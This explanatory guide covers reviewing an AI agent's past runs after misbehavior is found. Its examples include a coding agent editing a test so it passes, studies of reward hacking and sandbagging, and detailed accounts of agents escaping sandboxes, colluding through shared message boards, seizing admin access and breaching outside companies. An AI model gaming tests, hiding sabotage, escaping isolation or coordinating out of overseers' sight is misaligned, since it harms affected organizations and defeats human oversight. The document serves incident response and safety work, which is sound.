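# Reviewing an AI agent's past work after misbehavior is found

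## Why does one discovery cast doubt on an agent's other work?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by using software tools, for example to edit files, run programs, search the web or send messages. Companies use agents to write code, run experiments and test other AI systems. Sometimes an operator finds that an agent has cheated on a task, or has spoiled the work while making it look sound, and must decide what to do about everything the agent produced earlier. A look-back review is a search of those earlier runs and outputs. It borrows methods from computer security, where investigators trace what an intruder accessed or changed, and from auditing, where accountants judge a large set of records from a sample.

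Suppose a company has a coding agent fix bugs in its billing software, and an engineer assigns it a rounding error in the invoice code. A run is the agent's attempt at that one task, from the first instruction to the end. The model itself only produces text. The scaffold is the ordinary software around the model that gives it instructions, memory and tools. A tool call is a request by the model for an action, such as a command to start the tests. The chain of thought is the reasoning the model writes out before it acts or answers. The transcript is the record of the whole run: instructions, model output, tool calls and their results.

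In this run the agent rewrites the rounding function and starts the tests. One fails because the code returns 10.00 instead of 10.01. In its next tool call, the agent changes 10.01 to 10.00 in the test file. Every test now passes, the agent reports the bug as fixed, and the engineer accepts the code. Two weeks later a colleague notices the edited test. By then the company has 12,000 other runs from the same agent.

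The agent engaged in test-gaming, also called reward hacking, which means getting a passing score without doing the task as intended. Sabotage means deliberately making work worse or harmful while it appears sound. It would have been sabotage if the agent had passed every test honestly but also slipped in a flaw that let certain customers go unbilled.

Test-gaming and sabotage call for different searches. Agents game tests when an honest pass is hard to get, so a reviewer can start with broken tests and very difficult tasks. The traces tend to be close to the grading, such as an edited test file or answers copied into the code. Sabotage isn't tied to difficulty, so an agent could choose an easy task that nobody will check closely. The distinction isn't always clear in practice, since a cheating agent may also hide the cheat. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes a model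 that obtained the answer key for its task and then made its own answer worse, reasoning that a perfect score would look suspicious.

### The same weights in every run

An employer who catches a bookkeeper forging a receipt will check that bookkeeper's other files, but has little reason to suspect a different bookkeeper. The agent's 12,000 runs are like one bookkeeper's files, because they all came from the same weights, or at most from a few versions of them. Weights are the numbers that training sets and that determine how a model responds. Developers save versions of them, called checkpoints, at various points in training, and a company's agent may have moved from one checkpoint to another over the year. Whatever in the weights contributed to the edited test was also present in every other run on that checkpoint.

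Experiments on ordinary mistakes show that copies of a model can fail together. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) ran 18,000 missions in which one agent hands its work to a second. When both agents were copies of one model, both failed on 90% of the missions where either did. The handoff could explain some of this, because the second agent inherits the first one's errors. But replacing one of the two with a different model weakened the link significantly, so the shared weights account for part of it. In the card game Hanabi, *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) found that three copies of Claude Opus 5.5 were all wrong together 1.66 times as often as the difficulty of the question and the model's accuracy would predict. Two smaller models showed no such excess, so the size of the effect depends on the model. Both papers studied mistakes, not misconduct, but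 their results are a reason not to treat 12,000 runs of one model as if they were the work of 12,000 independent people.

Agents with identical weights can behave differently, though. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that they could pass only by cheating in a way their instructions forbade. Working alone, 7% of the agents running one OpenAI model cheated. When agents on the same model worked in teams and could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% did. After reading one sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty team record and no such sentence. A model can therefore have a disposition to cheat in every run but act on it in very few, depending on what the scaffold shows it. The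 disposition can also be missing, as with Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it was shown a teammate's accepted cheat.

An agent also differs from the bookkeeper in what it remembers. A person who gets away with a forgery remembers it the next month, but many agents start each run with no memory of earlier ones. Within a single run, though, earlier cheating does matter. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026), models played ten games of Wordle in a row with full memory of the earlier games, and a model that had cheated once was almost certain to cheat again. Among Vaid's agents, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a fresh problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first problem came with an empty record. The figure fell to 39% when a new agent took over with only the first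 one's written notes. So the rest of the run in which the misbehavior was found deserves the most suspicion, followed by runs that could read its output. Agents do find ways to share information. Greenblatt (2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate test environments used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat.

### Four explanations

The right remedy depends on why the agent edited the test. The essay *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of a model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was confused, a simple filter that holds destructive commands for a user's approval should be enough, but if it meant to escape oversight, it will find a way around the filter. Knowing the cause also helps a reviewer decide where to look among the 12,000 runs, because each plausible cause would produce a different pattern of further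 cases.

The misbehavior may have been a one-off. Models generate text partly by chance, so the same task can go differently on a second attempt, and an odd combination of instructions can lead to an odd act that never recurs. If so, the reviewer should find almost no misbehavior in the agent's other work, and rerunning the task should seldom reproduce the edit. Operators will like this explanation, and it is plausible. The essay collects ten alarming cases from the research literature that turned out to have benign explanations. But one transcript can rarely establish that an act was a one-off. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), discussing reports from real use, points out that the boundary between following instructions badly and pursuing a different goal is blurred.

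Perhaps the environment was at fault. The old invoices might have been wrong and 10.00 right, in which case no honest code could have passed. Further cases should then cluster around the same tests, and agents built on other models should cheat there too. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) measured this with three commercial coding agents. On 145 sound problems, the agents wrote the expected answers directly into their code 0.7%, 2.1% and 0% of the time. On nine problems whose tests broke the stated rules or rejected valid answers, the rates were 44%, 33% and 22% (four, three and two problems). The second set is tiny and the models date from 2025, but the gap is far too wide to be explained by the small sample. Some of the attempts to copy in answers failed even the tests the agent could see, so a reviewer who reads only the runs that passed would miss them.

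A bad test does not clear the agent, of course. It could have reported the problem, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in Vaid's experiments.

If an agent were generally disposed to pass tests by any means, it would cheat across unrelated projects, even where the tests were sound, and more often on harder tasks. Roth and colleagues tested five models on three puzzle games with five levels of difficulty each, and most of the models cheated steadily more as the puzzles got harder. Cheating across different kinds of work is the telling sign of a general disposition. After OpenAI's models were found to have cheated on tests both within and outside computer security, Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities and motivations of agents, compared them in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) to a pupil who cheats in every class, not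 only in computer class.

However, an agent with a general tendency to misbehave may give in to some temptations much more often than others. In Roth and colleagues' wider set of games, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read a hidden solution file in 1.8% of its sessions and exploited a planted programming bug in 36%. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 0% and 28%. A reviewer who finds no edited test files in the billing runs has therefore learned little about whether the agent exploited bugs in another project.

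Targeted sabotage is the hardest of the four explanations to search for, because it predicts only a few cases, in places where damage matters and inspection is light. The difficulty of a task would not help a reviewer find them. The case that was found would also be a poor sample of the rest, since it was presumably the worst hidden. The essay argues that a competent misaligned model would tend to act where a bad act could pass for a mistake. That argument isn't based on a count of cases, and the record so far points mostly toward cheating to finish the task. An edited test in a rounding fix looks like test-gaming. A reviewer would want some further reason, such as harm that did nothing to raise the agent's score, before making sabotage the leading explanation, but it should stay on the list because wrongly ruling it out could do serious harm.

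Two of these explanations can be true at once. Often a faulty test gives the agent an opportunity to misbehave, and a disposition leads the agent to take it. If reviewers stop at the faulty test, they will fix the test but leave the disposition unchanged.

### How the case came to light

What the company can infer about the other 12,000 runs depends a good deal on how the colleague came to notice the edited test.

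Suppose the company had drawn 50 runs at random, read them all carefully, and found one bad run. The estimated rate would be 2%, but with a sample this small, the standard exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% interval runs from about 0.05% to 10.6%. If the true rate were 0.05%, a sample of 50 would include a bad run only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 10.6%, the sample would include one or none only about 2.5% of the time. Across 12,000 runs, that is between 6 and nearly 1,300 bad runs. The result is also strong evidence against the bad run being a one-off, because if only one of the 12,000 were bad, a random sample of 50 would have had a 1 in 240 chance of including it.

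Now suppose a customer complained about a wrong invoice, and the engineers traced it to the edited test. This doesn't give a rate of misbehavior, because nobody knows how many runs could have led to a complaint, or how many bad runs harmed no one or harmed someone who never checked the bill. If most other bad runs did no visible harm, a complaint is about as likely whether this was the only bad run or one of hundreds. Other ways of discovering misbehavior fall in between. An automated alarm for edits to test files detects only those edits, so what it catches shows little about other kinds of cheating. A search limited to the hardest tasks can give a rate only for hard tasks.

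The best-known figures on cheating by agents need the same care. They come from the first Frontier Risk Report by METR, an independent organization that tests AI models. METR published it in May 2026 after gaining access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to the summary in *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents overreached, deceived their operators, or both. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the incidents came from published documents, private reports by companies, and cheating in METR's own tests. Like the customer's complaint, the 44 incidents prove that such things happen, but we can't calculate how often without knowing the total number of runs.

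METR also reported a rate, finding that the agent had cheated in at least 16% of apparently successful runs on tasks that take people more than eight hours. This is useful for a look-back review because an operator would have accepted the output of those runs. The rate does not apply to 12,000 small bug fixes, where the true share is probably much lower. It may also be too low for the worst tasks. 80,000 Hours quotes METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one programming task once it was hard enough, and attributes the much lower rates in companies' own documents to easier tasks. METR saw agents go to great lengths to finish a task or appear to finish it, but outside artificial scenarios it knew of none that took egregious actions to gain long-term power.

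Cheating on this scale can make a whole body of results unusable. METR later tested GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate how long a task it could handle, measured in human working time. The estimate ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours depending on how METR counted the cheating attempts, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

A look-back review is meant to reduce that kind of uncertainty enough for an operator to act. The company in the example would first stop the agent, or limit what it can do, and preserve the records before routine deletion removes them. It would then define the review population, which is the full set of past runs the review should cover, and decide which to read first. Before relying on the transcripts, it would check that they contain enough detail, that none are missing and that nobody, including the agent, has altered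 them. People, and usually other AI models, would then read enough runs to support a claim about the ones left unread. For each bad run, the reviewers would try to tell misconduct from error, and the company would decide whether to keep, repair or discard the work and whom to inform. These steps may not happen strictly in order, because a new kind of cheat found halfway through can send the reviewers back to transcripts they had already cleared.

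Reviewing an agent's past work after finding misbehavior was mostly a hypothetical exercise until two public disclosures in July 2026. On July 21, OpenAI revealed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident mainly to an internal research model. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own past tests, and on July 30 Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three break-ins at outside organizations. Anthropic at first considered them closer to an operational failure but later judged them to be misalignment.

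## What should be stopped and preserved first?

By the time the colleague notices the edited test, some of the evidence is already gone. An agent usually works in a container, an isolated software environment that the scaffold creates for one run and deletes afterward, so any files the agent left there two weeks ago no longer exist. The transcripts probably still exist, but perhaps not for long. If the company deletes each transcript after a year, and the 12,000 runs are spread evenly over that year, it loses about 33 transcripts for each day it waits to preserve them.

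*Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002), a computer security guide, advises investigators to collect evidence in order of volatility, starting with whatever will disappear soonest. On a typical computer, that means the processor's small stores of data, then the memory and the lists of running programs and network connections, then temporary files, the disk, logs on other machines, the network layout and finally archived backups. The guide also advises collecting evidence before analyzing it.

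The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2006 *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* ranks sources of evidence by their likely value and the effort of getting them, as well as by volatility. A log file that a program will overwrite tonight may need to be copied before a computer's memory, if copying the memory would take hours and probably yield nothing useful. The guide's default is to keep anything investigators are unsure about. They should make a master copy and a working copy, and examine only the working copy. To check a copy, they compare its digest with the original's. A digest is a short string calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if the contents change. If the evidence might be used in court or in a disciplinary hearing, they also need a chain of custody, which is a log of who held the evidence, when, and what they did with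 it.

The current NIST guidance, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), is less specific. It replaced an older handbook and leaves out detailed instructions because they change too often and vary too much between organizations to cover in one document. It keeps the priorities: contain the incident, protect the integrity of the data and record its source, and look for signs of trouble beyond the systems known to be affected. Investigators who skip that last search or do it superficially may let the incident continue elsewhere indefinitely.

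### A preservation list for agents

The two older guides predate AI agents and the newest one leaves the steps to the reader, so an operator has to adapt them. A reasonable order is:

1. Suspend automatic deletion. This takes minutes and protects most of what follows. It should cover expiring transcripts, logs that overwrite themselves, and the scaffold's routine of deleting a container when a run ends.
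2. Take snapshots of live containers and shared storage. A snapshot is a copy of a system's state at one moment. A container's memory and temporary files vanish with the run. Shared storage lasts longer, but other agents may still be changing it. It includes code repositories, package servers and any notes that one run leaves for the next.
3. Copy the logs that outside systems keep, such as network records, cloud account records and the model provider's record of requests. The agent had less opportunity to alter these, so investigators can check the transcript against them. Brezinski and Killalea recommend noting how far each system's clock is off, since otherwise nobody can put events from different logs in order.
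4. Save the prompts, the scaffold version and the sampling settings, which control how much chance enters into the model's choice of each word. These can matter as much as the weights. After its July 2026 incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during one security test could drop more than 100-fold under the scaffold and instructions of the public ChatGPT product. An investigator who reran the model in the wrong scaffold might conclude that it was harmless.
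5. Revoke the agent's credentials, meaning the passwords, keys and access tokens it held or could have read. Before doing so, responders should record what each one opened, because that list shows where else to look.
6. Keep the exact checkpoint in a form that can still run, together with the software it needs. A developer can do this at leisure. A company that rents its model can't, so it should record the precise version and ask the provider not to retire it.

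If the agent is still doing damage, revoking its credentials comes first. Someone should also keep a timestamped log of what responders do, because every command they type changes the system a little, and a reviewer may later mistake their commands for the agent's.

The billing company can still lose evidence, even though the container from the suspicious run is already gone and nothing seems urgent. Suspending deletion, saving the scaffold and securing the model version would protect most of that evidence.

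### Stopping the agent without losing the evidence

The choice is harder when an agent is caught while still misbehaving, because stopping it at once limits the harm but can destroy evidence. Brezinski and Killalea warn against shutting a machine down before all the evidence is collected, and add that even disconnecting it from the network can trigger a program that wipes evidence when it detects it is offline. According to NIST, an ordinary shutdown may delete temporary files, while cutting the power preserves them but can corrupt open files.

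Before stopping an intruder, some organizations divert them into a controlled environment and watch them to learn more. Nelson and colleagues caution that this delay can be dangerous, because the intruder may gain more access or reach other systems in the meantime.

Snapshots make the choice easier. Many containers and virtual machines can be paused, which stops every program inside before it can run any cleanup. The operator then copies the memory and disk and leaves the original paused. The agent can do nothing more there, and investigators can examine the copy without rushing. Ending the run normally, like an ordinary shutdown, can destroy evidence because the scaffold may delete the container as its last step.

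Pausing an agent and taking a snapshot works only on machines the operator controls. Pausing a container doesn't stop a script the agent has already started on someone else's server, so responders should cut network access and revoke credentials at the same time. The snapshot will contain any passwords that were in memory, so it needs protection. If thousands of agents are running, there may be too many to copy. The operator could then freeze the ones connected to the alert plus a random sample of the others, and stop the rest. If even that would take too long, stopping serious harm should come before preserving evidence.

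### What OpenAI knew, kept and missed

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes one response almost hour by hour. The company was training and testing agents in containers, many of which were supposed to have no internet access. It let agents install software from Artifactory, a server that stores software packages, and many agents shared the same credential for it.

On May 12, an agent that lacked a file for its training task left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day, and the server gradually became a message board. By May 26, agents had used the server to reach the internet, partly by using information from the board. An internal team noticed the message-board activity and forbidden internet access around that time. OpenAI's report doesn't mention anyone saving a copy of the board during that period or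 halting the training.

The next warning came on June 27, when a security tool detected scanning of the internal network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws, and saw that agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop, and they may have thought signs of hacking were normal in a test of hacking ability. But agents had gained administrator access to the Artifactory server the day before, and they used that access to install their own software there until July 4. Responders found evidence of this only after the server failed.

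That happened late on July 4, under the load of the agents' activity. On July 5 the responders discovered an unauthorized account and the agents' software. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials, which is close to what the standards recommend. Preserving the storage was probably useful. OpenAI's later timetable dates agents' files on the old server to the minute, as far back as April 20, although it doesn't name the source of those times.

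The responders treated the problem mainly as a break-in to one server. They blocked the route to administrator access and rebuilt the machine, and OpenAI says this cleared the message board as a side effect. The leaders of the response either did not know about the board or did not understand its importance, even though one team had seen it in May and other responders had identified it on June 27. Preserving evidence helps little if the people deciding whether to restart don't know what it contains.

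OpenAI resumed its security tests on July 7. Just after midnight UTC on July 8, agents were back on the internet, and by that afternoon they had started a new message board on the rebuilt server. OpenAI had trained these agents while the first board was in use. Rebuilding the server removed the messages but not anything the model had learned from them.

Between July 11 and July 13, agents broke into Hugging Face using flaws in its systems and credentials that its users had accidentally exposed online. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI did not notice, and it had not applied its chain-of-thought monitors to these tests. It later calculated that its newer monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

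Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and disclosed it publicly on July 16, without knowing whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how it closed the holes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. It also used AI models to reconstruct the timeline from a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder, which took hours instead of days. The first models it tried came from commercial providers, whose safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. Hugging Face then switched to running GLM-5.2, a model with publicly available weights, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. It advises others to have such a model tested and ready before an incident. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was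 affected.

OpenAI's security tool raised another alert at 12:03 UTC on July 19, over unusual account activity involving Artifactory. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets, such as stored keys, from OpenAI's cloud systems, took control of a machine that ran their containers and created an administrator account. Possible evidence was also lost before anyone had stopped the runs. OpenAI's timetable lists the deletion, at 17:11, of containers and storage that agents had created, but not who deleted them.

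The connection to Hugging Face emerged on July 20 because both it and OpenAI had kept records. Agents had been storing files in an account on another company's service. OpenAI removed those files from public view but preserved them, and found Hugging Face credentials among them. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials, and that its own investigation had found OpenAI's server name and the same storage account. If OpenAI had just deleted the files as malicious, it would have had less to compare with Hugging Face's records.

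Responders also disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts and blocked ExploitGym from running. A copy of the main message board dates from the same day. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) says that agents already had enough access by then to make altering it feasible, but that it was unlikely any had done so.

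Shutting down the models took longer. By July 23, staff had reported that all work involving the main model's family had stopped, and OpenAI had locked down the weights. On July 25, it stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it. On July 29, it found another checkpoint from the family that was still getting a little traffic, and shut it down. An operator needs a list of every saved version and every place where one is running. It should build that list from records of what its machines are doing, since teams may not remember a version they hardly use.

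### Copy what agents leave behind, then remove it

On July 19, in a separate test, agents running a different internal model also became administrators of the Artifactory server. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this model as from the same family as Astra, which was then OpenAI's next model. Its agents found key material that earlier agents had left in a part of the server that anyone could read, and used it to make a new administrator credential without having to steal the key again. Shutting down the model behind the earlier activity would not have prevented this, because the key material was on the server.

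OpenAI had not yet discovered the theft of the key, so this wasn't careless cleanup. But once an operator knows that agents have misbehaved, it should search shared systems for any notes, programs, accounts, scheduled jobs and stolen keys they left there. Responders should copy each item to storage that no agent can reach before they delete it. Deleting first would destroy evidence, but anything left in place may be useful to the next agent. Responders should also replace the stolen keys, so that any copies nobody has found stop working.

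The same goes for less dramatic misbehavior. Suppose the billing agent had saved a note in the project's shared instructions saying that the quickest fix for a failing invoice test is to edit the expected amount. Switching to a new model would leave the note in place, and the new model might follow it.

### The cost of locking the model away

OpenAI deactivated the main model, encrypted it, moved its checkpoints to restricted storage and removed the available copies from where researchers had kept them. After that, nobody could start the model by mistake, and it was harder to steal. But when Wijk and colleagues came to OpenAI's offices to study the incident for METR, they could not run the model, and OpenAI told them its own researchers could not either.

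They could still read about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, but they couldn't test that reasoning on the model that produced it. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognized that this was outside its task. Another agent then posted the word GO with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent went ahead. The message may have changed its decision, or the agent might soon have gone ahead anyway. One way to find out is resampling, which requires access to the model. It means running the model again from a chosen point in the transcript, here with and without the message, and counting how often it proceeds.

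The agreed scope of the investigation also excluded the question of whether these agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. That question would have been hard to answer from transcripts alone, even with a wider scope.

There is a good argument for the lock, since agents running this model had already broken out of one isolated environment and OpenAI had reason to doubt the next one. But the danger of running a model depends largely on what it is connected to. To resample a single step, investigators only need to give the model text and read its output. If the model outputs a command, they don't have to run it. An operator could keep one encrypted copy that a few named people can run on machines with no network connection, and record every session. Experiments in which the model acts over many steps would need simulated tools and carry more risk, so an operator might reasonably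 refuse those for a while.

Investigators may need training records as well as the model. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to search training data with AI classifiers, for example to see how often similar incidents occurred during training. METR also sees value in experiments that remove parts of the training data to learn how they influenced the behavior. A developer that suspends deletion of transcripts should therefore also suspend deletion of its training records.

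### OpenAI's 30-minute limit

After the incident, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. Fortune (2026) reported in mid-August that OpenAI's largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, were still on hold while smaller runs continued. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning or testing.

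When a monitor finds concerning activity, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes, and the most severe alerts page responders at any hour. If responders can't establish within 30 minutes of the page that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also working on a way to stop a test automatically if nobody answers, and on tools to halt all runs of a particular task or agent at once. A planned protocol will specify who may pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart.

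The new rule matters most when responders are unsure. On June 27, the on-call staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. To let it continue under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false, which they couldn't have done because the network scanning was real. The July 19 alert came from a different kind of monitor, but if someone had been paged immediately, the same limit would have required a pause by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets.

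Such a strict rule will sometimes interrupt harmless work. But if responders can pause a run and later resume it from a snapshot, a false alarm does little more than delay the work. OpenAI's published plan has no similar rule for preserving evidence, such as a list of what to copy before a paused run is shut down permanently. An operator that adopts the 30-minute limit would benefit from adding one, so that whoever responds to the alert also knows to keep the container.

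## Which past runs come under suspicion, and which should be read first?

Once its records are safe, the billing company has to decide which runs to review. The 12,000 coding runs it has counted may not be the right set, because a support team may be using the same model under another product name, and some of the 12,000 may come from an older version that never edited a test. Before anyone starts searching, an engineer should list the runs to be reviewed, one per row, so that the company can say what it searched even if it finds nothing.

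Each row should record whatever could connect the run to a bad one: the model version, the scaffold, the task environment and its supplier, the credentials the agent held, the storage it could read or write, any other agents it started, and the start and end times. The task environment is the set of files, programs, tests and simulated machines the agent works with.

### What connects one run to another

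Every run on the checkpoint that misbehaved is under suspicion. Neighboring checkpoints are harder to judge, because a model can pick up a habit partway through training. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of training and resumed from a checkpoint that had not yet learned the habit. A reviewer can likewise rerun checkpoints in the situation that led to the misbehavior. If an early checkpoint behaves well and a later one doesn't, the early one's runs can wait. Runs of any model trained from the later checkpoint are also under suspicion, even if that model has a different product name. A company that rents its model can't trace which checkpoint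 it was trained from, so it has to ask the provider.

Runs of the same model in other scaffolds still belong in the review, even if the model misbehaves far less often in them. The scaffold also limits what an agent could have damaged. An agent without network access could still have edited a test, but it would have had to get around that restriction before breaking into another company's server.

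Some task environments produce much more misbehavior than others. Anthropic says that defective training environments, such as tasks an agent can complete only by cheating, contribute disproportionately to it. In about 0.025% of Claude Mythos 5's training episodes, Anthropic found the model excusing reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. Those episodes were concentrated in one group of computer-use tasks, and the intended solution to some of these tasks was unavailable. Runs in other environments from the same supplier also come under suspicion, since a company that makes a mistake in one environment may well have repeated it in others.

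Credentials connect runs that otherwise have nothing in common. METR (2026) describes a break-in in March 2026, when outside attackers stole a key to its account for public models and spent about $600,000 worth of free credits over three weeks. METR traced the spending to a researcher's server, which a software flaw had exposed to the internet. It copied the server's contents for investigators, replaced every credential on the machine, and copied and then wiped the researcher's laptop. METR and an outside security firm then looked for signs of further access and concluded that the attackers had taken only the one key. A reviewer can trace an agent in the same way, from the misused key to the machine that held it, then to the other keys on that machine and the systems they open. Shared credentials, like the one for OpenAI's package server, make this harder, because a log that records only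 the credential can't show which agent used it. Every run that held the credential then stays under suspicion until other evidence clears it.

Shared storage can connect more runs than anyone intended. The message board on OpenAI's package server held more than 70,000 messages and files, by Redwood Research's count. Agents may also use storage that doesn't belong to the operator. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that OpenAI's agents had also turned an outside wiki into a message board, and that OpenAI did not disclose this for weeks. A reviewer therefore needs to know which outside sites agents wrote to, as well as which internal folders they shared. Any run that could read the storage is connected to any run that wrote to it, even if the two used different models.

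Some agents hand parts of a task to other agents, called subagents, which often have their own transcripts. The main transcript may show only the request and the subagent's answer. If the billing agent asked a subagent to "get the invoice tests passing", the edit to the test file would appear in the subagent's transcript, which a list of only the main runs would omit.

Time is the easiest boundary to get wrong. It is safer to start the review from the day the conditions for the misbehavior first existed, such as the first use of the checkpoint or of the faulty environment, than from the date of the earliest known case. The end point is the day the last copy of the agent stopped running, which can be well after someone discovered the problem. When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI set the dates in scope as June 26 to July 13, and virtually all the transcripts the investigators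 reviewed dated from July 7 or later, according to METR (2026). That was reasonable for studying the attack itself, but agents had been leaving one another notes on the server since May 12, so a review of everything those notes influenced would have to go back to that date.

Including every run with any of these connections may bring in nearly everything the company has, while requiring all of them may leave only a single run. The company can list runs generously, search them by machine and have people read only a small part. If the billing company adds 3,000 runs by the support team's agent and 25,000 subagent logs to its original 12,000 runs, a simple program can search all 40,000 for edited test files in an afternoon. People need to read a support conversation only if the search flags it or if it has some connection to a bad run besides using the same model.

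### Working outward from confirmed cases

Security investigators use the word indicator for a trace that suggests an intrusion, such as the address of a server that the intruder's software contacted. They search every system for the indicators they have, check each match, study the confirmed cases for new indicators, and then search again. The date of a confirmed case may also move the start of the review back.

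The colleague's discovery gives the billing company one indicator to search for, a changed expected value in a test file. Suppose the search finds 60 runs with such a change. Reviewers read them and find that 48 were legitimate, for example because the company had changed its rounding policy, and that the agent cheated in the other 12. In two of those 12, the agent had also told the testing software to skip a test that kept failing. The company then searches for skipped tests and finds five more bad runs. One took place in March on the previous checkpoint, two months before the earliest case known until then, so the company extends the review back to the first day of that checkpoint. In another, the agent had first read a note in the project's shared instructions that recommended skipping the test. The company now has reason to look more closely at every run in which the agent could have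 read the note, and at the run in which the agent wrote it.

The technique needs some adjustment for AI agents. Human intruders often reuse the same malicious file, so investigators can search for an exact copy. An agent tends to write new commands and programs in each run, so a search for exact wording may miss the next case. Searching for a kind of action usually works better, such as lowering a test's standard or using a key that the task did not supply. Some actions look suspicious only in combination. A single failed login means little, but 40 runs that each try one password against the same server are suspicious. In *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), the consultancy IANS similarly recommends that companies gather their logs in one place and compare behavior across runs.

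The search can go on for a long time, so the operator needs a rule for stopping. It could reasonably stop when a full round of searching finds no new bad runs or indicators, and searching one step beyond each edge of the population also finds nothing. For time, that step might be the month before the current start date. For environments, it might be the same supplier's other products, and for credentials, the systems that a stolen key could have opened. Each step outward tends to add more runs with weaker connections to the known cases, and eventually the likely findings no longer justify the effort. An operator that stops for that reason should record where it stopped, so that it can resume there if it later discovers something new.

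Even a completed search can miss misbehavior unlike anything the investigators know about, such as a flaw planted in the billing code.

### Anthropic's search of its own tests

On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic began looking for evidence that its Claude models had also reached the internet from cybersecurity tests that should have been sealed off. On the first day it identified transcripts where this might have happened and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents. The review covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have obtained internet access. The three incidents accounted for six of those runs, or about one in 23,500.

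All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional organization's machine and retrieve hidden information. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web domain matched the fictional target's name, and got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's live data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One system belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the remaining run, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and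 broke into one company's application.

On July 27, Anthropic notified the three affected organizations and Irregular, the security company that had supplied the exercises. The two organizations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic also gave PyPI's staff indicators from the malicious package so they could search their own records. Three days later it published its findings and urged other AI companies to do similar reviews.

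Anthropic's earlier checks were unlikely to catch these runs. It had monitored some high-risk tests live, but says it generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterward, and that outside suppliers' tests were the biggest gap. With six bad runs among 141,006, a random sample of 1,000 would include at least one only about 4% of the time. Reviewers usually find misbehavior this rare only when they have a specific reason to look for it.

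In August, while gathering transcripts for METR's independent investigation of the incidents, Anthropic found a set that the July search had missed, from runs that also had internet access. One contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after losing access to its intended target. This incident dated from January, although Anthropic had reported in July that the earliest were from April. Anthropic explains that it had relied on an agentic search, in which AI agents chose where to look, because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly.

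Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. These included everything from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, along with training environments, subagent logs and many tests unrelated to security. A first screen looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses, and passed on 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, for Claude to review. Anthropic found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

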